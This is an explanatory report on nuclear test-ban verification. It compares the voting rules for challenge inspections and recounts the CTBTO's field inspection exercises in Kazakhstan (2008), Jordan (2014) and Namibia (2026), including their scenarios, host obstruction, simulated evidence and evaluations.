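Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, one member state can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a place in another member state. The convention has a red-light rule, meaning that the inspection goes ahead unless the convention's 41-member council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it takes three quarters of the whole council, or 31 members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. An inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members don't vote against it.

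This rule was hard to negotiate. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and Johnson records the view that it did so to embarrass the Soviet Union, which it expected to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1988, American defence and intelligence officials began to consider what foreign inspectors might see at American facilities. By 1991 the United States was proposing a much weaker procedure. Australia and the United Kingdom worked out the compromise, which included managed access and ways to discourage hostile requests. Some of the same diplomats later negotiated the test ban, and a few hoped to reopen the argument in those talks.

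No state requested a challenge inspection from 1997 until at least 2024, although states did not all trust each other. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, for example, the British government blamed Russia and asked the convention's organisation to test samples collected in England. It did not request an inspection in Russia, although one could have gone ahead if only eleven members had declined to block it.

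### Could politics block a justified inspection?

Under the test-ban treaty, any 22 of the Executive Council's 51 members can block an inspection, even if they don't believe the suspected state is innocent. Some may depend on that state for trade or weapons, and others may not want to choose between two powerful countries. Because members serve fixed terms, a government planning a secret test could also wait for a friendlier Council.

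One reply is that much of the effect of inspections comes from deterrence. Johnson compares them to random drug tests for athletes, who are less likely to cheat if a test could come at any time. But an athlete's test does not depend on a committee vote, so the comparison fits the chemical convention better than the test ban. A state that is confident 22 members won't vote for an inspection has little reason to fear one.

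A tester would find it difficult to be confident in advance that the vote would fail, because it cannot know how much gas will escape or how clear the seismic signal will be, and neutral governments would find it awkward to abstain if the evidence were strong. The threat of inspection is therefore most credible against a large or leaky test, which the monitoring network would probably expose anyway. It is least credible against a small, well-contained test, where inspectors would be most useful but a member could reasonably say that it was not convinced. Every hesitant member could have said this about the two faint tremors near Lop Nur in 2020.

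Obstructing an inspection would be visible and would do some political damage, because all the data behind a request go to every member state and the Director-General must report the Council's decision to all of them within 24 hours. A suspected state that gave no convincing explanation would look worse after a narrow vote in its favour than before the request. But the members who protect it would suffer little, because Article IV does not require them to give reasons and they can block the inspection by abstaining. Under the chemical convention, they would have to vote against it and call the request baseless. A red-light rule thus makes obstruction more visible, and the test-ban negotiators gave up that advantage when they settled on 30 votes in favour.

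The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that the voting rule matters less than critics assume. Its members have had the easier rule for decades without using it. A state that asks for an inspection may have to reveal what its intelligence services know, and it risks facing an inspection request in return or finding nothing. Lowering the test-ban threshold from 30 votes to 26 would remove none of these problems.

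States might be more willing to request inspections under the test ban than they have been under the chemical convention. The chemical convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites and for other kinds of technical help, so its members can often pursue a suspicion without a challenge. The test-ban negotiators decided that routine inspections were unnecessary, and their treaty offers only one kind of inspection. Shared seismic data would also let a state raise a suspected test without revealing a secret source, which is rarely possible with a hidden chemical plant.

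The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention also does not show that a demanding threshold is harmless. A government that hesitates when it is almost certain to get its inspection will hesitate more if it may lose a vote. Defeat would give the suspected state something close to an acquittal, even if 29 members had voted to send inspectors. China treated Floyd's first statement on the Lop Nur event as full proof of its innocence, and it could use a failed vote to make that claim much more forcefully.

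## The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan

In October 1998 American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons centre in the Urals, to rehearse inspections on paper. Each country wrote one scenario and played the inspected state in it, while the other played the inspectors. Both scenarios hid a nuclear explosion that the suspected state explained as mine blasting. Both inspection teams found the explosion, in games that covered the first 25 days of an inspection in two and a half days. The Russian team spread its 30 seismic sensors over a grid with 4-kilometre spacing. The American team put a few sensors at five places it thought likely, but all five were wrong, and it had to move the sensors when the data pointed elsewhere. Four evaluators, two from each country, judged the exercise a success, but they noticed that the treaty's wording could be disputed on whether inspectors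 could spread their initial flight over several days. Both hosts had also been very cooperative, and the game had skipped most of the logistics. The evaluators recommended harder scenarios, then outdoor work with real instruments, and eventually trial inspections involving many countries.

In September 2008, the CTBTO held its first integrated field exercise, which combined nearly all the parts of an on-site inspection that earlier exercises had tested separately. About 200 people and 50 tonnes of equipment travelled to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests between 1949 and 1989. According to *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*, a report from the camp in the American magazine Arms Control Today, the organisation spent about $6 million on the exercise, not counting money and equipment donated by the European Union and eight states.

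### The case against Arcania

The organisers invented two neighbouring countries, Arcania and Fiducia, both members of a treaty already in force. On 22 August the monitoring network recorded a seismic event of magnitude 4.05 at Arcania's old test site, which Arcania said it had closed in 1989. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake some 20 kilometres from the location the International Data Centre had estimated. Fiducia did not believe this and requested an inspection.

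*Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, an eyewitness account by Rebecca Johnson (2008), describes the evidence in the inspection request. Besides the seismic data, Fiducia reported that it had observed more military activity near the site and had detected caesium-137 a few days after the event. The caesium was weak evidence on its own because, with a half-life of about 30 years, it could have come from old tests.

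In the exercise's script, the Executive Council approved the inspection on 27 August. The inspectors arrived in Almaty, which stood in for Arcania's capital, Utopium, on 1 September, ten days after the event. Their search area was a rectangle of 25 by 40 kilometres, or 1,000 square kilometres, the largest the treaty allows. If the rectangle was centred on the Data Centre's estimate of the event's location, the earthquake that Arcania described would have been near the edge or outside it.

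Wang Jun of the CTBTO led the inspection team. According to CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)*, the team had 49 members but never had more than the permitted 40 in the field. John Walker, a British disarmament expert, led the Arcanian side, playing a foreign ministry official whose job was to be difficult. A control team ran the scenario and supplied invented data, and ten evaluators watched both sides. Fiducia proposed an observer named Colonel Ayam Aspay, which sounds like "I am a spy", and Arcania refused to admit him, as the treaty allows.

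China, Iran and Israel, none of which had ratified the treaty, were among seven countries that sent observers. The United States government sent nobody, although some independent American experts came as observers or evaluators. The Bush administration had boycotted the Vienna talks on inspections since 2001 and withheld funding for all inspection work.

### Storms, broken seals and a no-fly zone

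Arcania began objecting on the first day. When Wang presented his plan for flights, the Arcanians declared one large part of the area a no-fly zone and another a low-flight zone, and pointed out that the treaty entitled the team to only one flight. They also named several restricted areas, citing national security, old radioactive contamination and unexploded ammunition.

The team then spent 21 hours on a train and most of a day on buses to reach its camp. An Arcanian equipment specialist found broken seals on many of the containers. The inspectors argued that many of the seals had been broken inside the host country, but he insisted on checking the contents. The checks and safety briefings used up the morning set aside for the first flight. Heavy rain and wind then grounded the helicopter for two more days. Ground teams still went out to install sensors.

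The camp was at least four hours' drive from the nearest town. Impurities in the local diesel repeatedly shut down the computer-controlled generators brought in for the exercise, cutting off the camp's power, while the older Kazakh generators ran without trouble. For safety reasons, Kazakhstan limited the inspectors to six hours a day in the field. That gave them about 100 hours over the 17 days of field activity, in an area with almost no roads.

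By the second week the weather had improved enough for the helicopter to fly. After several rounds of talks, Arcania allowed flights over the no-fly zone to measure gamma radiation, provided that the inspectors left their cameras and binoculars behind. Johnson (2008), who was on board as an observer, reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that the two sides also considered fitting blinds to the helicopter's windows but dropped the idea, partly because they expected a bumpy ride.

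The flights and ground surveys found patches of radiation, most of which appeared to come from the real Soviet tests. The team's 28 small groups of seismic sensors covered 80 to 90 percent of the area. They were sensitive enough to locate a few blasts, each equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite, that local people apparently set off at the edge of the area on 10 and 11 September. During the first week, the sensors detected no aftershocks that fitted an earthquake there. The lack of aftershocks did not support Arcania's account, but it was not evidence of a nuclear test either, since an underground explosion normally causes aftershocks too.

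### What the first report found

The team sent its progress report to the Director-General on 12 September. It had found no radioactivity that pointed to a recent explosion, but it listed several odd things on the ground:

- trucks and trailers at a borehole where nobody was building anything
- a patch of scraped earth
- a new-looking concrete platform, four metres across, on top of another borehole
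- an orange trailer and a tent with no obvious purpose.

The organisers had planted about a dozen such clues. The inspectors found most of them during the exercise but could not yet tell whether they formed a pattern. The seismic survey had not narrowed down the location of the event, so the team refused to rule out any part of the area, although it named three places as priorities. The Arcanians were frustrated that such an inconclusive report was enough to keep the inspection going, but under the treaty an inspection continues by default at this stage.

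### The dispute of 15 September

Arcania had kept the inspectors out of one area from the beginning, saying that its forces were clearing unexploded ammunition there. On 15 September it announced that the clearance was finished and opened the area, but declared a restricted-access site inside, two kilometres by two, the largest size allowed. Walker also confined the inspectors to the northern part of the area, set a 500-metre line around three sides of the site and prescribed their routes.

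Wang accepted that Arcania could restrict the site itself, but argued that it had no right to decide where inspectors went outside the site. He accused it of breaking the treaty. Walker cited strict orders from his defence department and told him, "Take it or leave it!" Wang decided to leave and announced that the team would pack up the next day.

That evening Wang spoke by teleconference with the person playing the Director-General. He then privately proposed to Walker that the team fly over the restricted site with gamma radiation equipment, and Walker agreed. The inspection continued with this additional measurement, and the limits on the ground stayed largely in place.

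If Arcania had really tested a weapon there, the two-week delay would have mattered more than the argument at the end, because about 84 percent of the xenon-133 present on 1 September would have decayed by 15 September. Arcania could gain that time without breaking any rule. A claim about unexploded ammunition at an old firing range is plausible and hard to check from outside.

### The second period

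From mid-September the team could use more intrusive methods. Inspectors searched the top five metres of soil with ground-penetrating radar and measured the magnetic field with hand-held instruments and a sensor hung from the helicopter. They passed electric current through the ground to survey depths of up to about 100 metres, and used artificial electromagnetic fields for depths of 500 metres and more. These surveys are slow and cover small areas, so the team had to rely on its earlier findings to decide where to use them.

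The search area contained about 30 boreholes from Soviet underground tests. The surveys detected changes that these tests had caused more than 20 years earlier, including in the groundwater. This was probably the strongest technical result of the exercise, because the changes were real rather than simulated.

The team also sampled air from one-metre holes to look for argon-37, which nobody had done in a field exercise before. It used a mobile detector that China had developed and donated. The inspectors tried ten techniques in total. *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring* (Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues, 2009) groups them into visual observation, seismic monitoring for aftershocks, radioactivity measurements and geophysical surveys.

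On 21 September Walker finally invited Wang to the restricted site to see the orange trailer and the tent. Walker kept him at a distance and would not let him take a sample, but collected some soil himself and gave it to him.

### No explosion, but something to hide

The inspectors found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion. According to the CTBTO's account, an earthquake had most probably caused the signals, as Arcania claimed. The team's own report reached no verdict, and Arcania signed it only to acknowledge its contents.

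The scenario did include an earthquake, but it struck while Arcania was preparing a nuclear test. The tent covered the borehole for the device, the trailer was meant to hold the control instruments, and a trench for cables ran between them.

Wang called this scenario "very dubious". The treaty does not ban test preparations, because the negotiators thought such a ban too hard to verify, and his team had instructions to look for signs of an explosion. He added that most nuclear-armed states still maintain their test sites, so inspectors could find similar equipment where no test was imminent. Walker replied that a real inspection might have nothing to find, but the team must still follow up every suspicious feature, so false leads are fair to include in an exercise.

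The exercise scenario tested how inspectors deal with a state that is hiding something outside their mandate, which may be the usual situation at a military site. It did not test whether they could find evidence of a nuclear explosion, and the hosts' restrictions would have made that hard to test anyway.

| | Under the treaty | In Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the inspection | Up to 60 days, or 130 with an extension | 23 days, 17 of them with field work |
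| Drilling for radioactive samples | Allowed if the Council agrees | None, because each hole would cost millions of dollars |
| Soil samples | Allowed | Ruled out by the Kazakh hosts |
| Analysis of air samples | Allowed | Ruled out by the hosts, so controllers invented the results |

Arms Control Today reported the restrictions on samples and suggests that former operators of the test site in Russia may have been behind them. Its report does not fully match the CTBTO's account, in which the argon samples went to a field laboratory to be examined with the Chinese detector. Wang said afterwards, "Had there been OSI-relevant radionuclides present, we would have found them" (OSI stands for on-site inspection). The exercise only partly supports this claim. The radiation surveys from the air and on the ground matched the known contamination of the site, but the laboratory results that should reveal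 a fresh explosion were partly fictional.

### What the evaluations found wanting

The CTBTO set aside 2009 to evaluate the exercise. Some of the problems were legal. The two sides had argued over whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. Nobody was sure what to do when inspectors accidentally recorded something outside their mandate, for example whether to delete all the data from that trip or only the extra information. The manual that should settle such questions was a draft that had grown to 766 pages by 2005 and was full of unresolved points. Governments had agreed on a 174-page version for this exercise only.

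A leaked American diplomatic cable, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2009), reports other lessons from an August 2009 meeting of the treaty's technical working group. Inspectors had needed clearer procedures for marking the boundaries of the search area. The people playing Arcania had not known some of their key treaty obligations, which suggests that a real government, with less time to prepare, might know even fewer. The organisers therefore proposed a list of the practical help an inspected state should expect to give. This too was contentious, and Iran objected when the United States suggested that the inspected state should limit its own activities near the search area to avoid disturbing the measurements.

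A workshop of inspection experts also reviewed the exercise in 2009. According to *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, many parts of the system still needed development, and the organisation could not develop them all at once. The technical priorities included sampling of radioactive particles and noble gases, visual observation, and infrared imaging. The staff lacked the expertise for some of this work, so the workshop recommended hiring more people or borrowing experts from governments. Wang told the working group that technical work on inspections had clearly dropped off in 2000, when the United States and other major players left the programme. By the time Wang spoke, the United States had returned, but Iran and Brazil would not endorse the workshop's recommendations, so the group could not adopt them.

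### What the CTBTO changed

The organisation drew up an action plan for 2009 to 2013, with smaller exercises each year leading to another large one. It planned to expand its pool of trained stand-in inspectors from 50 to 100, though according to the American cable, almost none of the new nominees had experience of nuclear matters or inspections. Its inspection budget was to rise by 23 percent the following year while its total budget stayed flat.

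Experts also rewrote the list of inspection equipment. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney, 2011) describes the seismic, photographic and navigation equipment as relatively well defined, and the imaging and radioactivity equipment as still needing considerable work. The second group includes the tools most likely to show that an explosion was nuclear.

The largest gap in the 2008 exercise was that it did not test whether the organisation could get inspectors to another country within six days of a request. Its script started with the Council's approval already given and a team ready to travel. The CTBTO first rehearsed the launch phase in April 2012, at its equipment store in Guntramsdorf, a village south of Vienna. CTBTO's *How does it all start?* describes the scenario, in which the invented state of Equilibria accused its neighbour Forestia of a test on 14 April. The six-day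 period began two days later, on a Monday morning.

Staff emailed about 120 potential inspectors without warning, and about 40 said they were available, just enough for a full team if they had the right mix of skills. Other staff arranged flights and visas and prepared an estimated 100 tonnes of equipment, twice what had gone to Kazakhstan. On the Friday the head of the organisation signed the inspection mandate and confirmed that the team had met every deadline. But most of this happened on paper. The organisers flew in only two inspectors, from Mexico and China, and neither they nor the equipment had to enter a country that opposed the inspection.

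In September 2012 the organisation rehearsed the team's arrival, setting up camp and the closing stages of an inspection. *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20* (Sweeney, 2013) describes considerable progress since 2008 in logistics, administration and planning. Participants still wanted more attention to health and safety and to equipment checks at the camp, which had helped delay the first flight over Arcania. The organisation rehearsed the search last, in a two-week exercise in Hungary in the early summer of 2013.

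## The 2014 exercise in Jordan

After smaller rehearsals in 2012 and 2013, the CTBTO held its second integrated field exercise in Jordan from 3 November to 9 December 2014. The organisers simulated a hidden nuclear test somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres of mountains and canyons beside the Dead Sea, whereas in Kazakhstan they had simulated hidden preparations for a test. The inspectors had to find the site and collect evidence that a hostile government could not easily explain away.

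The fullest account is *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby 2015), a report for Arms Control Today. Jenifer Mackby, who had been secretary of the treaty negotiations in Geneva, watched the exercise as a technical observer. She counts 200 experts from 44 countries, and 40 people served as inspectors. The CTBTO's annual report for 2014 gives a total of more than 360 people from 53 states, but this includes visiting dignitaries.

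The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques in the treaty and 150 tonnes of equipment, compared with ten techniques and a third as much equipment in Kazakhstan in 2008. The organisation spent $10 million, and the European Union and ten states contributed another $10 million in money and in kind. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) estimated the total cost at $10.3 million, including contributions, but that estimate was made before the exercise had finished.

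The United States, which had not taken part in 2008, sent experts from its weapons laboratories. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel also took part. Like the United States, they were among the 44 states whose ratification the treaty needs to enter into force, and had signed but not ratified it.

### The case against Maridia

Gordon MacLeod, the project manager, told EARTH magazine that the planners first asked what the monitoring network would detect from a real test, then worked backwards to conditions on the ground (Oleson 2015, *On-site inspections*). In their scenario, the treaty had been in force for six months. At 5:54 on the morning of 28 October, the network recorded a magnitude 4 event in the invented state of Maridia that did not look like an earthquake to a trained analyst. An international station and a national station in neighbouring Alluvia then detected xenon-133 coming from Maridia,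 and Alluvia asked for an inspection.

This was a stronger case than the one against Arcania in 2008, which rested partly on caesium that could have been decades old. Xenon-133 decays so fast that the gas over Maridia had to be recent, though it did not have to come from a bomb.

Maridia called the accusation false and offered an innocent explanation for each signal. Three tectonic plates meet in its part of the Middle East, and it produced a map of fault lines as evidence that the event was an earthquake. It said the xenon came from a plant to the southwest that made molybdenum-99, a medical isotope, by splitting uranium. The plant operated from 20 to 31 October, and Maridia dismissed the reading at Alluvia's station on the same grounds.

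Each explanation was plausible on its own, since isotope plants release xenon and the region has earthquakes. But Maridia's account required both an earthquake that resembled an explosion and xenon from somewhere else that happened to arrive just afterwards. Members of a real Executive Council might have disagreed about how likely that was, and any member who preferred to abstain would have had a reason to.

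The exercise skipped this argument. In the script, the Council approved the inspection on 3 November, and the organisers gave no tally because play began after the vote. According to Kimball, Alluvia requested the inspection five days after the first readings, on about 2 November, so the fictional Council took roughly one day of the four it is allowed.

The launch was more realistic than in 2008, when the script started with a team ready to travel. Staff in Vienna called up inspectors from the roster, arranged visas and flights to Amman, checked 431 pieces of equipment and shipped everything in sealed containers within six days. Some containers let inspectors run generators and sensors without unpacking them. But the organisation had spent three years preparing, so the call is very unlikely to have surprised anyone.

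The table lists the dates. Its last column gives the share of the xenon-133 from an explosion on 28 October that would not yet have decayed.

| Date in 2014 | Days after the event | Stage | Xenon-133 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 November | 6 | The Council approves the inspection | 45% |
| 11 November | 14 | The inspectors begin their search | 16% |
| 22 November | 25 | The team submits its preliminary report | 4% |
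| 26 November | 29 | The probes for sampling soil gas arrive | 2% |
| 2 December | 35 | The team has found xenon several times at one site | 1% |

### From 1,000 square kilometres to two sites

Aftershocks fade quickly, so the team prioritised setting up 18 seismic stations. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) reports that each station was a cluster of four sensors about 100 metres across, and that one aim was to record shocks as small as magnitude −2.0. At the same distance, such a shock moves the ground a million times less than the event that had started the inspection. The mountains made this harder than the team had expected from trials in Austria and Hungary. By 22 November the stations had detected four small local events, and the team classified one as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock.

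Meanwhile, inspectors with hand-held cameras flew over the whole area by helicopter. They looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth and roads that led nowhere, and used satellite images to see what had changed. They outlined each suspicious place on the map as a "polygon", and had 29 by 20 November. The work had taken 137 missions, counting sampling and laboratory work at the base. On 35 of these, inspectors examined a place from the ground.

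Some of the obstacles were real. Landowners and Bedouin herders had to agree before the team could install sensors or measure radiation on their land. Rodents gnawed through cables almost every day, and some data was lost as a result.

The treaty gives a team 25 days for this first period, but the organisers allowed ten, from 11 to 20 November. The preliminary report noted "a discrepancy" between Maridia's explanations and the team's findings, and said the team had not finished collecting facts. The inspection therefore continued.

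Most of the southern polygons soon dropped down the list or off it. Inspectors had found nothing of interest there, and a further flight and the International Data Centre's updated estimate of the epicentre also counted against them. The monitoring network therefore continued to help after the inspectors arrived. Two polygons, numbers 18 and 29, stayed at the top. On 15 November Oleg Rozhkov, who ran the CTBTO's inspection division, had described a scenario in which the team quickly narrowed its search to four areas, but five days later it still had 29 areas.

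### The locked door and the quarry

In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at some newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in the side of a hill. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission they drew air from behind the door through a tube, compressed it into a tank and took it to the laboratory at their base.

An inspector on the hill above was wiping a pipe that stuck out of the ground, to collect traces for analysis, when its cap came off in his hand. Inspectors have to ask before they touch anything, and Maridia's senior representative took advantage of the accident. He demanded an explanation, suggested that the man might have to leave, and threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again. The inspector said that the hinge had been broken and that he was as surprised as anyone.

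The quarrel came at a bad time, because the team wanted to bring in two geoprobes the next day. These machines push holes up to about five metres into the ground and travel on large flatbed trucks. Maridia replied that permission for such equipment usually took three weeks, by which time the search would have ended. The team leader concluded that Maridia wanted his inspectors out of the area, and decided to move on to more intrusive techniques. At polygon 18 the inspectors marked out a grid of small squares and measured gravity in each one, since gravity is slightly weaker above an empty tunnel.

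Polygon 29 lay in an old quarry. Inspectors saw a pipe with wires coming out of it, and cracked buildings and freshly ploughed land nearby. Satellite photographs showed that someone had improved the road since September. An earthquake could also have cracked the buildings, and roads get improved for many reasons, but the wires suggested instruments underground.

When Maridia noticed the team's interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. Arcania had used the same right in 2008 to protect a place that did hold a secret. Restricting a site only after inspectors have begun to look at it gains a state some time but also gives the inspectors a reason to look harder, as Maridia's restriction seems to have done.

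The geoprobes arrived on 26 November, a few days late. At the quarry the inspectors put tubes into the new holes and drew air from the soil overnight into a large yellow balloon. As the machine worked, one of the Maridians kept repeating, "You will find nothing. My country is innocent." Mackby does not say whether the holes were inside the restricted site or next to it.

### What the gas could prove

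The soil gas at polygon 29 contained argon-37 and two radioactive forms of xenon, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. An expert told Mackby that the levels could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. The team also found iodine-131 at the quarry. On 6 December the two sides signed a document listing the findings, but Maridia still maintained that there had been no test.

Maridia's last defence was weaker than its first but not absurd. It said the iodine-131 had spilled during a groundwater study that used it as a tracer. Iodine-131 decays partly into xenon-131m, so a spill could also have accounted for some of that gas. The argon-37 could have formed naturally in the quarry's limestone, which is rich in calcium, because neutrons from cosmic rays turn a little of that calcium into argon-37.

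The xenon-133 was much harder to explain. It does not come from iodine-131, so the isotope plant was Maridia's only remaining explanation. Air from a distant plant can seep into soil, but it would probably do so across the area, not mainly at one quarry. To make this argument properly, a team needs comparison samples from places it does not suspect. Experts who watched the exercise thought the inspectors had taken too few samples.

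As the treaty requires, the inspectors gave no verdict, but some experts said privately that the findings pointed to an underground nuclear explosion in polygon 29.

### How the organisers made the evidence

Nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so the organisers had to create the clues for the inspectors to find. A task force under Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, had worked on them since November 2012 and had compared 150 possible locations. Its experts came from Germany, Israel and the five recognised nuclear powers, and several had worked on real tests. The inspectors did not know the scenario in advance.

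According to *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques* (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016), the task force modelled the seismic event that started the inspection, gave the inspectors the data, and buried pipes and borehole casings for them to find with their instruments. Mackby reports that the designers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, presumably so that the stations in the field had something to record.

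Simulating radioactivity required more care. Bowyer (2015) explains in *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris* that the most realistic method might have been to make fresh fission products in a reactor and spread them on and under the ground. The planners wanted something safe and affordable that would still challenge the team, so they chose sealed radioactive sources and noble gases in containers. The controllers added radioactive gas to some samples before the laboratory analysed them.

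The discovery at the quarry was therefore partly real. The inspectors picked out one site from a very large area without knowing its location in advance, while Maridia obstructed them, and the pipes and wires were physically there. The laboratory also correctly measured radioactive gas in a sample that contained it. But no gas had risen through the rock from an explosion. After 35 days only about 1 percent of the xenon-133 would have remained, and the scenario's writers decided how much of that reached the surface.

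In a real inspection, the geology would determine whether gas reached the surface, and it might trap all of it. The exercise could not show how often a team in the right place would find gas. The controllers could also introduce new elements to keep the inspection within the scenario and ensure it met its objectives. This is sensible in an expensive rehearsal, but it makes success less informative about how a real inspection would go.

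### Looking for particles instead of gas

An underground explosion that leaks may also leave solid radioactive particles on the ground. Each kind of particle emits gamma rays with its own set of energies, so a detector that sorts gamma rays by energy can identify it. Inspectors can place the detector over the soil or collect samples to measure in a laboratory. Measuring on the spot covers ground faster, but a laboratory can shield a sample from natural radiation and measure it for longer.

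*Radionuclide observables during the Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2016 study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, compared the two methods for the Jordanian scenario. It assumed an underground explosion of 500 to 2,000 tonnes and examined 17 kinds of particle that would point to a nuclear test. Because the exercise site held no fallout from a test, the study combined measurements made there with modelled data. In this comparison, laboratory measurement was more sensitive and the better choice, both in the weeks available in Jordan and within the time limits of a real inspection.

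Steven Kreek of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was more favourable to measurement in the field. Kreek (2015), in *Comparing In situ gamma spectroscopy and laboratory assay of environmental particulate samples*, reports an experiment comparing the two methods with equipment like that in the exercise. For many kinds of particle, the field detector was about as sensitive as the laboratory. The teams in Jordan had used field detectors mainly to survey large areas, and Kreek suggested also using them to decide where to take samples.

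His point about sampling is important because the laboratory could handle only a few samples a day. Blanchard (2015), in *Performances and lessons learned with a transportable radionuclide laboratory*, counts slightly more than 150 samples and field readings in four weeks, or one for every six or seven square kilometres if spread evenly. Even a very sensitive laboratory is of little use if the soil comes from the wrong place, so a team would do best to search with field detectors and confirm in the laboratory. Blanchard also wanted the laboratory to be ready sooner after the team arrives.

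A later study from Pacific Northwest, *The 2014 Integrated Field Exercise of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty revisited* (2018), used the same scenario, with a yield of 500 tonnes, to examine what the international monitoring stations would pick up. Some radioactive xenon decays into solid elements, and the study found that these particles can be easier to detect than the gas, depending on when the xenon escapes. The stations measure gas and particles separately, and the study recommended linking the two when analysts rate how suspicious a sample is. A matching result from both kinds of measurement could help the Council decide whether the xenon came from a bomb or an isotope plant.

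### Flaws in the search

The experts who spoke to Mackby thought well of the exercise overall but had several criticisms:

- Some inspectors walked past obvious clues.
- The team underestimated how long it would take to reach some sites.
- It had not studied its data well enough beforehand to rule out places where nobody could have carried out a test.
- It was slow to find the iodine-131 at the quarry.

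The team also had equipment problems. A high-resolution camera failed on an early flight, some radiation detectors malfunctioned, and other faults delayed later flights. The experts suspected that staff had not run the equipment often enough while it was in storage in Vienna. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who had helped write the scenario, saw "dramatic progress" since 2008 but wanted the team to upload and process its data faster.

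Some of these faults came from the compressed timetable. The inspection lasted 30 days, 23 of them in search periods, while the treaty allows up to 130 days. Charles Carrigan, a Livermore physicist who played a member of the Maridian team, regretted having so little time to try so many techniques. With more time, a team could revisit places it had missed and take more samples. But extra weeks would not have brought back the xenon, so slow driving and broken detectors in the first days would do as much harm in a real inspection as they did in Jordan.

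Two techniques, resonance seismometry and drilling, remained untried. The geoprobes reached only the top few metres of soil, far above any cavity that a nuclear explosion would leave.

### Whether hiding a test is hopeless

On 9 December, in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), Executive Secretary Lassina Zerbo said that the exercise had shown it to be "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us" and that the organisation had mastered every part of the verification system. Three weeks earlier he had said that the exercise and the detection of North Korea's tests proved the organisation ready to detect any type of nuclear test.

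The exercise supports the narrower conclusion that inspectors can follow a trail of evidence across difficult country when there is one, as the organisers had made sure there was. The imaginary explosion had a yield of at least 500 tonnes, the network's current detection threshold, and leaked enough xenon for two stations to detect. A state that wanted to hide a test would choose a smaller device, bury it well and perhaps use decoupling. The network might then provide too little evidence to win a vote for an inspection, and inspectors who did arrive might find no gas.

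John Walker, who had played the obstructive Arcanian official in 2008, headed the evaluation in 2014. He judged early on that the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on the one in Kazakhstan. That judgement is easier to defend than Zerbo's claim.

After the exercise, the organisation looked for ways to improve its inspections. CTBTO's *On-site inspection workshop in Israel to evaluate IFE14* (2015) describes a meeting of about 100 experts from 30 countries in Ramat-Gan in April 2015, co-hosted by the Israel Atomic Energy Commission. A second workshop was due to follow in Vienna. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2015* (2016), the evaluation then informed a new plan for developing inspections from 2016 to 2019, along with plans for more training and better techniques.

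Some of the problems have persisted. In June 2026 the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) published a comparison of the two exercises by four research fellows from Egypt, Italy, Kazakhstan and Russia. The fellows recommended more training in the regions and a larger role for young professionals, according to *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*, a summary by Open Nuclear Network, which employs one of them. They also wanted the organisation to improve its logistics and integrate its data better, which is close to what Sankey had asked for in the field twelve years earlier.

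## The 2026 exercise in Namibia and the limits of all three exercises

The CTBTO held its third integrated field exercise, twelve years after the second, from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region on Namibia's Atlantic coast. Sri Lanka was the original host, and New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* still gave it as the venue when Floyd won a second term in late 2024, but Sri Lanka withdrew and Namibia offered to host. CTBTO (2025) confirmed the change in November without mentioning Sri Lanka. The organisation had already held its last large rehearsal, in Hungary in 2024. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reports that it involved 40 stand-in inspectors, more than 130 participants from 42 countries and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment.

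### A search among uranium mines

Floyd told Черненко that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russians, were taking part in Namibia. They brought about 150 tonnes of equipment, as much as in Jordan, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The inspectors were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) puts the search area at about 900 square kilometres and the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, or roughly nine million US dollars. The exercise in Jordan cost the organisation ten million, and donors gave another ten million. Money was tight in 2026 because member states had adopted a two-year budget with no increase, even for inflation. In the CTBTO annual report, Floyd called voluntary contributions "increasingly critical".

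Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an area stretching from the Khan River to the Rössing Mine, a large open-pit uranium mine, and Valencia, where a company plans another. Naturally uranium-rich soil raises radiation readings throughout the area, and open-pit mines regularly blast rock. A state accused of a test there could plausibly attribute a tremor to blasting and a radioactive patch to the soil. This makes the area harder to search than one with little natural radioactivity, but also more representative of real disputes, in which there are usually plausible innocent explanations.

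Little of the scenario is public. The inspectors were investigating a suspected secret nuclear test, and other participants played the accused state and the states that had asked for the inspection. The names of these invented states and the signal that triggered the inspection do not seem to have been made public, and it is unclear whether the planners used the mines.

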